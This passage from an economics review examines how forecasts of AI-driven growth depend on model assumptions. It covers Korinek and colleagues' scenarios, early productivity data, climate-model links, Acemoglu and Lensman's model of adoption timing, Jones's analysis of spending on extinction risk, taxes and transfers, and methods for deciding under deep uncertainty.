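A reader who checks only whether the GDP figure is robust would conclude that this input hardly matters.

Changing one input at a time also misses the effects of changing several together. In the substantial scenario, total labour income rises by about 0.8 percent of GDP. Korinek and colleagues kept that scenario's pace of AI but lowered ε to 1 and used the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job searches. GDP was still 7.2 percent above the path without AI, but labour income fell by 4.3 percent of GDP.

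Scenarios avoid that problem by changing many inputs together, but these three have no probabilities attached, and Korinek and colleagues say they are not predictions. Readers who want an average forecast have to choose the probabilities themselves, and the result depends heavily on them. With a 90 percent chance of the modest scenario and a 10 percent chance of the extreme one, the expected GDP gain is 4.7 percent, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the extreme scenario. The range from 1.6 to 32 percent is not a confidence interval either, because nothing in the method ensures that the true value lies inside it.

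Monte Carlo runs draw every chosen input at random from a range and repeat the calculation thousands of times. Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff speeds used this method, as did Tadepalli, with 200,000 draws. The method handles combinations of inputs well and produces what looks like a probability. But the ranges are usually judgements, and the draws cover only the inputs the modeller decided to vary. As with DICE, the method also cannot show that the equations are wrong.

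The fourth method is to publish the model as a tool and let readers set the inputs. Epoch AI did this for GATE, the MIT Stone Center for the four-factor formula, and Korinek and colleagues for their scenarios. Such tools make hidden parameter values easy to find, but they are much less helpful for noticing a missing equation. For example, a user who tries every slider in the scenario tool will never get a singularity, and may wrongly conclude that one is impossible.

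The methods work best together. Monte Carlo runs can identify the few inputs that matter most, and a public tool then lets readers change them. For AI growth models, running the same inputs through two models with different equations would be more informative, because the choice of equations determines whether growth can accelerate at all.

### What the economic data show so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper from November, reviews the American evidence, mostly as it stood in June. Investment in data centres has surged, pushing up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise the overall inflation rate. AI use is growing fast, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs are small and mixed, with some signs of change among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations.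 Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the rise predates generative AI.

A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) distinguishes growth from building data centres from growth due to the use of AI. Spending on construction and chips raises GDP at once, even if the AI turns out to be useless. Only growth from using AI would confirm the task-based models, and the note found limited signs of it in output and employment data. Financial markets, by contrast, have responded strongly to news about AI.

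The latest productivity figures are easy to misread because growth can swing from one quarter to the next by more than any effect that the scenarios predict for 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent that quarter, but by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a rise of 2.1 percent over the full year to that quarter, so the three earlier quarters must have averaged only about 1.6 percent.

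The early differences are small in Korinek and colleagues' equations. The table's first row extends their curves back by one year. The table leaves out unemployment, and including it would slightly lower the growth figures in the extreme scenario.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per worker, year to mid-2026 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| GDP growth during 2027 | 2.2% | 3.3% | about 7% |
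| Share of all work done with AI at the start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |

The official figure of 2.1 percent matches the substantial scenario, but the match is very weak evidence for that scenario. The model assumes that output per worker would have grown by 1.67 percent without AI. The official figure would fit the extreme scenario if the true trend were half a point lower, and would imply no AI effect if it were half a point higher. Economists cannot measure the underlying trend that precisely, and Carollo and colleagues' finding about the timing of the rise suggests that the trend was already improving.

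All three scenarios therefore predict small effects so far. AI did only about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, so even large savings on that work barely change the total. The scenarios differ in how fast this share grows, and an S-shaped curve looks almost the same at the start whether it will rise quickly or slowly. But growth near 7 percent during 2027 would be unmistakable, so that year's figures could rule out the extreme scenario. They would be much less useful for separating the modest scenario from the substantial one, because a one-point difference in a single year's growth is within normal variation.

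Measuring AI use directly would distinguish the modest and substantial scenarios sooner, because by the start of 2028 the share of work done with AI is nearly twice as high in the substantial one. Surveys already ask firms whether they use AI, but few measure how much of the work it does.

GATE's default run has growth of 23 percent in 2027, but no official figure for late 2026 suggests that such an acceleration is about to begin. This is evidence against that forecast but only weak evidence against GATE's equations, because less aggressive inputs produce a later start. Acemoglu's forecast is hard to test because it has AI adding only about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth, which is too little to detect.

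The models may also be wrong about how AI raises productivity. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that many firms had adopted AI but few used it deeply. Executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains, and the gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs. The four-factor formula and the scenario model both treat AI as something that makes existing tasks cheaper. If AI's main benefit is better products, official statistics may miss part of the gain, and a model based on cost savings leaves out its main source.

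### When an AI forecast enters a climate model

Some researchers put AI growth forecasts into climate models, so the forecasts' hidden assumptions affect the climate results. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports that John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk added AI to En-ROADS, a public climate simulator. They estimate that AI's own emissions will add about 0.1 degrees of warming by 2100. Cutting the energy AI needs to a quarter hardly changes the total, partly because people use more AI when it is cheaper.

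In En-ROADS, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 to 3.6 degrees if AI eventually makes the world economy 25 percent larger. That increase is three times the effect of AI's own emissions. Reaching 25 percent in 2100 would take about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. The warming estimate therefore depends on how much AI raises growth, and forecasts of that differ by far more than 0.3 points.

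*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* adds AI to the DICE model and compares two growth paths. Income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year if AI resembles earlier information technology and by 4.1 percent in 2100 if it resembles an industrial revolution, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. If climate policy stays weak, the first path adds 0.1 degrees of warming by 2100 and the second adds 0.8.

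In this model, computing sometimes adds more emissions than economic growth does. On the fast path, emissions from computing rise by 40 billion tons of CO2 a year by 2100, about twice the increase from the rest of the economy. But computing emissions are that high only because the fast path makes AI so profitable that people build far more of it, so the growth assumption determines both figures.

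The study's 2,000 Monte Carlo simulations varied only three inputs: how much AI helps people adapt to warming, how quickly its carbon intensity falls and how much it cuts emissions elsewhere. The growth path stayed fixed in every run, so the shaded bands on the charts leave out the choice between the two paths, which the study describes as a deeper source of uncertainty.

That choice also changes the social cost of carbon. With weak climate policy, the cost in 2100 is $492 a ton without AI. It falls to $376 on the slow path, because AI helps people adapt, and rises to $4,107 on the fast path. The slow path is based on a review of published estimates, including Acemoglu's. There was little direct evidence for the fast path, so the study relied on past industrial revolutions. It calls the result explosive growth, although 4.1 percent a year is far below both the usual threshold of 30 percent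 and the 15.4 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. A government that used these estimates would be relying on a growth forecast that few climate officials have examined.

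## How policy recommendations move with the assumptions

Governments have to decide how quickly to let AI spread, how much to spend on making it safer and how to divide the income it creates. Economists have modeled each of these decisions, but each model's advice reverses as its inputs vary within the range that careful people defend.

### How fast to adopt AI

A slower rollout of AI would give people time to discover its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out when that would be worth the lost output. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one lies ahead. If disaster strikes, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage they suffer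 grows with the power of the technology. A sector should switch once

extra output this year > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × present value of the loss if stuck

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, twice a median expert estimate of existential risk, because they also count lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the yearly chance starts at 1 percent. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it after a disaster. The yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the discount rate is 4 percent.

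In a sector where the damage would be three times its output, the present value of being stuck is a loss of about 193 years' output if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year. The expected loss is 0.5 percent of that, or nearly a year's output. If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the expected loss is more than five years' output. The two technologies start out equally productive, so the sector waits in both cases, but it waits longer when improvement is faster. Full adoption takes about 43 years at 2.6 percent and 59 years at 3.8 percent.

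The present value rises so steeply because the yearly loss is divided by the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, a gap of only 0.2 points at 3.8 percent. Changing the discount rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's equations, with everything else as they set it, gives these times to full adoption:

| Discount rate | Technology improves 2.6% a year | Technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
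| 4% | 43 years | 59 years |
| 4.5% | 39 years | 39 years |
| 5% | 36 years | 32 years |
| 7% | 28 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 22 years | 13 years |

Above 4.5 percent, the faster technology should be fully adopted first, which is the opposite of the paper's most surprising result. If the technology grows as fast as the discount rate or faster, present values become infinite, so the model gives no answer. At a 4 percent discount rate, the model therefore cannot be applied to any of the fast-growth forecasts.

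The table supports the economist James Broughel's suspicion of the Ramsey framework in his CEI article, but not his broader charge that the model lends academic cover to alarm about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman chose a discount rate of 4 percent to match a risk-free interest rate, and their households are risk-neutral, so the η term in the Ramsey rule drops out. With a ρ of 1 percent and an η of 2, consumption growth of 3.8 percent would imply a discount rate of 8.6 percent. Risk-averse households would also fear the disaster more, so adding η could speed up or slow adoption.

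The effect of faster improvement also depends on the size of the damage. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement makes the optimal adoption faster. The abstract of the working paper by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) did not mention this condition, but the published abstract restricts the result to large damages. Irreversibility affects the timetable even more. If one sector in twenty, rather than one in two, were unable to stop using the technology after a disaster, full adoption would take 15 years for the slower technology and 24 for the faster one.

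Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same pace whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, waiting teaches them little, and trying the technology in a few sectors would be better. They name this as a subject for future work.

Without intervention, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this, but the right tax is as sensitive to the assumptions as the adoption timetable is. Suppose the damage would be four times a sector's output, firms would bear half of it, and the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year. The right initial tax is then 500 percent of the sector's output at a discount rate of 4 percent, but 83 percent at 5 percent.

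The order in which sectors should adopt is much more stable. If sectors differ only in how much damage they could suffer, the most dangerous should adopt last at any discount rate or growth rate. Firms may choose a different order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax rate cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date.

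Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more sceptical of advance restrictions and finds that making firms liable for harm often works better. The best rule again depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. Liability works only if someone survives to sue and the firm can pay, so it suits harm from a faulty medical system better than a catastrophe.

### How much to spend on preventing extinction

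Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* examines how much extinction risk faster growth is worth. His *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) assumes that AI will be built anyway and considers how much people should spend to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when they faced a death risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts consider the risk from AI at least as large.

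In Jones's model, spending reduces a one-off extinction risk at the end of a decade. Approximately, the best share of GDP to spend is

share = W − 1/(ξ · T)

W is what people would pay, in years of income, to remove all the risk that money can remove. T is the number of years until the danger arrives. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove. Jones assumes a 1 percent risk, half of it removable. The remaining life of a typical American is worth about 120 years of consumption when the danger arrives, so W is 0.5 percent of 120, or 0.6. With ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, the formula gives 40 percent of GDP a year. The formula is an approximation that is poor for numbers this large, and the exact answer is 15.8 percent.

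| Input | Central value | Spending at a lower value | Spending at a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (share of 20%) | 20.8% (share of 80%) |
| Share of that removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 7.2% (ξ of 20%) | 12.5% (ξ of 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
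| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

Jones also drew the inputs at random ten million times. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws. In a third of the draws it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

Risk aversion determined almost all the results in *The A.I. Dilemma*, but it has little effect here. In Jones's equation, raising it from 1 to 3 lowers optimal spending only from 18 to 14 percent of GDP. The value of a life is set directly at $10 million, so risk aversion affects only how much utility people lose from the spending.

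These spending shares are inconsistent with Jones's own figures. At $10 million a life, eliminating all of the removable risk, half a percentage point, would be worth $50,000 to each person, but spending 15.8 percent of an $85,000 GDP per person for ten years would cost about $134,000. The model counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year when calculating the cost to people. The mistake does not affect the simpler estimate in the paper's abstract, which spreads the willingness to pay over twenty years to get 5 percent of GDP a year. The abstract notes that this result depends on how effective the spending is.

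Counting the cost in all ten years divides the benefit per dollar by ten. The best spending is then zero in the central case and in most of the random draws. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The best spending is about 8 percent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 percent, which is the median answer to some questions in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, and about 16 percent at a risk of 10 percent.

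Whether to count future people is an ethical choice that can also reverse the result. Jones's central case counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the recommended spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. When all ten years of cost are included, the same change raises it from zero to about 5 percent. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any special weight on the far future. Jones's central inputs do not support that claim when all ten years of cost are included, but the surveyed researchers' estimates of the risk do.

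The least certain input is ξ, since nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk. The model also treats the first billion dollars as hardly more effective than the hundredth billion, although the first would probably go to the best projects. In later slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of a percent of American GDP. That is about $290 per American, so at $10 million per life, the spending is justified if it lowers the extinction risk by 3 in 100,000. Readers can judge whether $100 billion would achieve that without accepting any of the numbers in the table.

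### How to share the gains

Labour's share of income falls in all three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published, to 45 percent in the extreme one. Total labour income is still slightly higher than it would have been without AI. The scenarios differ in how much income goes to capital and how much cognitive workers lose.

| Start of 2030, compared with the path without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
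|---|---|---|---|
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Total pay of cognitive occupations | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Transfer that would make up that loss | 0.1% of GDP | 1.6% of GDP | 9% of GDP |
| Share of the GDP gain it would use | 7% | 21% | 36% |

The modest scenario gives no reason to change the tax system. In the extreme scenario, the necessary transfer is about as large as Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues point out that no country has responded to a new technology with transfers on that scale, and that the American regions hurt by Chinese imports were mostly not compensated. When they combine the substantial pace of AI with scarce capital and extreme displacement, compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the extra GDP.

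Average wages fall if the elasticity of capital supply (ε) is below a threshold, which depends little on the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ). In the substantial scenario, the threshold is 1.3 at the usual σ of 0.5, 1.4 if σ is 0.3, and 1.1 if σ is 1. It depends more on how many new tasks AI creates for people. The threshold rises to 2.0 if AI creates none, and average wages rise at any ε if AI creates as many tasks as it takes over.

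ε also determines who pays a tax on capital. If investors respond to a lower return by building fewer machines, workers have less equipment and earn less. In Korinek and colleagues' equations for today's economy, the part of a small tax on the return to capital that comes out of wages is

share paid by workers = ε ÷ (ε + σ/0.6)

Workers' share of a capital tax rises with ε, the elasticity of capital supply, and falls with σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. When σ is 0.5, workers bear 55 percent of the tax if ε is 1, 78 percent if it is 3 and 88 percent if it is 6. When ε is 3, they bear 86 percent if σ is 0.3 and 64 percent if σ is 1. Wages are most likely to fall when ε is low, which is also when owners bear more of the tax. When ε is high, wages rise without policy support, and the tax would take back part of the gain. A country acting alone faces a higher ε than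 a group of countries that tax capital together, because its investors can build elsewhere.

A consumption tax does not fall on investment, but the amount it can raise depends on how much people consume. Raising 9 percent of GDP takes a rate of about 11 percent if consumption is 80 percent of output and about 20 percent if it is 44 percent, as in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy. Workers spend more of their income than owners do, so the tax would take a larger share of what they earn unless the government returned the money to them. If weak consumer demand holds growth back, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's model, a consumption tax makes the problem worse.

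A tax on AI use could discourage automation that displaces workers and saves little. A charge of 10 percent of a task's previous cost would stop automation that saves less than 10 percent but not automation that saves 55 percent. The tax would be a poor source of revenue, however. Even in the extreme scenario, spending on automated tasks is only about 12 percent of GDP, so raising 9 percent of GDP would mean collecting three-quarters of that spending in tax.

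In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) separated taxes that raise revenue from taxes that steer technology. When it is costly to redistribute income afterwards, governments should also favour technologies that raise the earnings of the lowest-paid. But steering becomes less powerful and less desirable as labour's role in the economy shrinks, so a robot tax makes more sense in the substantial scenario than in a world where machines do nearly everything. Korinek suggested that people in that world receive income that doesn't depend on work, such as a basic income or a share of capital for everyone.

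Such a share would give little protection by 2030. Suppose a public fund owned a tenth of today's capital, a stake worth about 35 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario the net return rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, which would give the fund an extra 0.6 percent of GDP a year. Most of the growth in capital income comes from newly built capital, which the fund would own only if it kept investing. The model has no monopoly profits. If a few AI companies earned them, shares in those companies would pay much more.

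### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Economists speak of deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the right model. One response is to look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever assumption is true. A common version, minimax regret, is to calculate how far each policy falls short of the best one under each assumption, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

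In an example based on Jones's spending problem, a government can spend 0, 1, 8 or 16 percent of GDP a year for a decade, and the extinction risk without spending may be 0.5, 5 or 10 percent. The table shows how far each option falls short of the best when all ten years of cost are included, as a percentage of one year's consumption.

| Spending | Risk 0.5% | Risk 5% | Risk 10% | Worst shortfall |
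|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 43 | 218 | 218 |
| 1% of GDP | 8 | 33 | 188 | 188 |
| 8% of GDP | 74 | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| 16% of GDP | 170 | 29 | 0 | 170 |

The method gives 8 percent, but it gives 1 percent if the government leaves out the 10 percent risk because it finds that figure absurd. The method doesn't require anyone to state a probability, but officials still have to decide which cases belong in the table, and that decision can change the answer as much as any parameter does. The method is still useful because officials can see which case they are arguing about.

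A second approach is insurance, which Weitzman recommended for climate policy. People buy insurance even though it costs more on average than it pays, because they need money most after a disaster. At an η of 2, an extra dollar is worth about twice as much to someone whose income has fallen by 31 percent, the drop in cognitive workers' total pay in the extreme scenario. A transfer that pays out only in that scenario is therefore worth having even if unlikely to be needed. Insurance can't help with extinction because no one would survive to receive the payment, so only prevention helps.

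The third approach is to wait for information. Waiting makes sense if the decision is hard to undo, delay does little harm, and useful evidence will arrive in the meantime. The decision about how large a new tax should be meets all three conditions fairly well, since Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Setting up the system to collect the tax and pay out the money does not, because in the extreme scenario a government that began drafting laws only when the data were clear would have about two years before unemployment reached 12 percent.

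Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should start building the capacity to regulate AI now, because rules written too early may be bad and rules written too late may not work. More than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement in July urging preparation (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Korinek, one of its organisers, told Lichtenberg (2026) that economists are "driving in the fog". Signatories who disagree about growth can support the statement's calls for institutions and better understanding.

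### Recommendations that hold in most models

The case for better measurement is the strongest. Nearly every reversal above depends on a number that could be estimated more accurately, such as how much of firms' work AI does, how quickly displaced workers find jobs, how fast investors add capital or how much a safety project lowers a risk. Measuring them is cheap and does not commit a government to a view about growth. In the spending example, if the three possible values of the risk were equally likely, knowing the true one before choosing would be worth about 40 percent of a year's consumption per person. No survey can establish the true value, but even slightly better knowledge of it would be worth more than the cost of a great deal of research.

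The statistics also need enough detail to show losses that don't appear in averages. In August, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that AI had not displaced workers widely, but that the AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19 percent. Korinek and Patrick McKelvey have proposed separate accounts for the "AI economy", which would show how much of GDP comes from producing AI.

Transfers that start automatically rank close behind. A law could tie payments to the unemployment rate among office workers or to their total pay. It would cost almost nothing in the modest scenario, 1.6 percent of GDP in the substantial one and 9 percent in the extreme one, so legislators would not have to agree on a forecast first. The weakness is that an ordinary recession also raises unemployment and could trigger the payments. Requiring high unemployment and a falling labour share to persist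 for several quarters would reduce mistaken payments but delay the needed ones.

Organisations should also keep their use of AI reversible, for example by running a new system alongside the old one and keeping staff who can do the work by hand. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, reversibility shortens the best delay from decades to about 15 or 24 years, so adoption can be both faster and safer. If no disaster comes, the loss is some duplicated effort. The policy is hardest to sustain where competitors drop their fallback systems to save money, so regulators would have to require it in places such as hospitals and power grids.

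Whether to build power stations and data centres faster depends on the model, which is why a recommendation needs testing in more than one. A higher ε raises GDP and wages in Korinek and colleagues' model, but technology companies already build too much in the BIS model, and the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model rejects very fast growth if it carries even a small risk of extinction. The case for building faster depends on the world resembling the first model, so it is weaker than the case for measurement, automatic transfers or reversible use.
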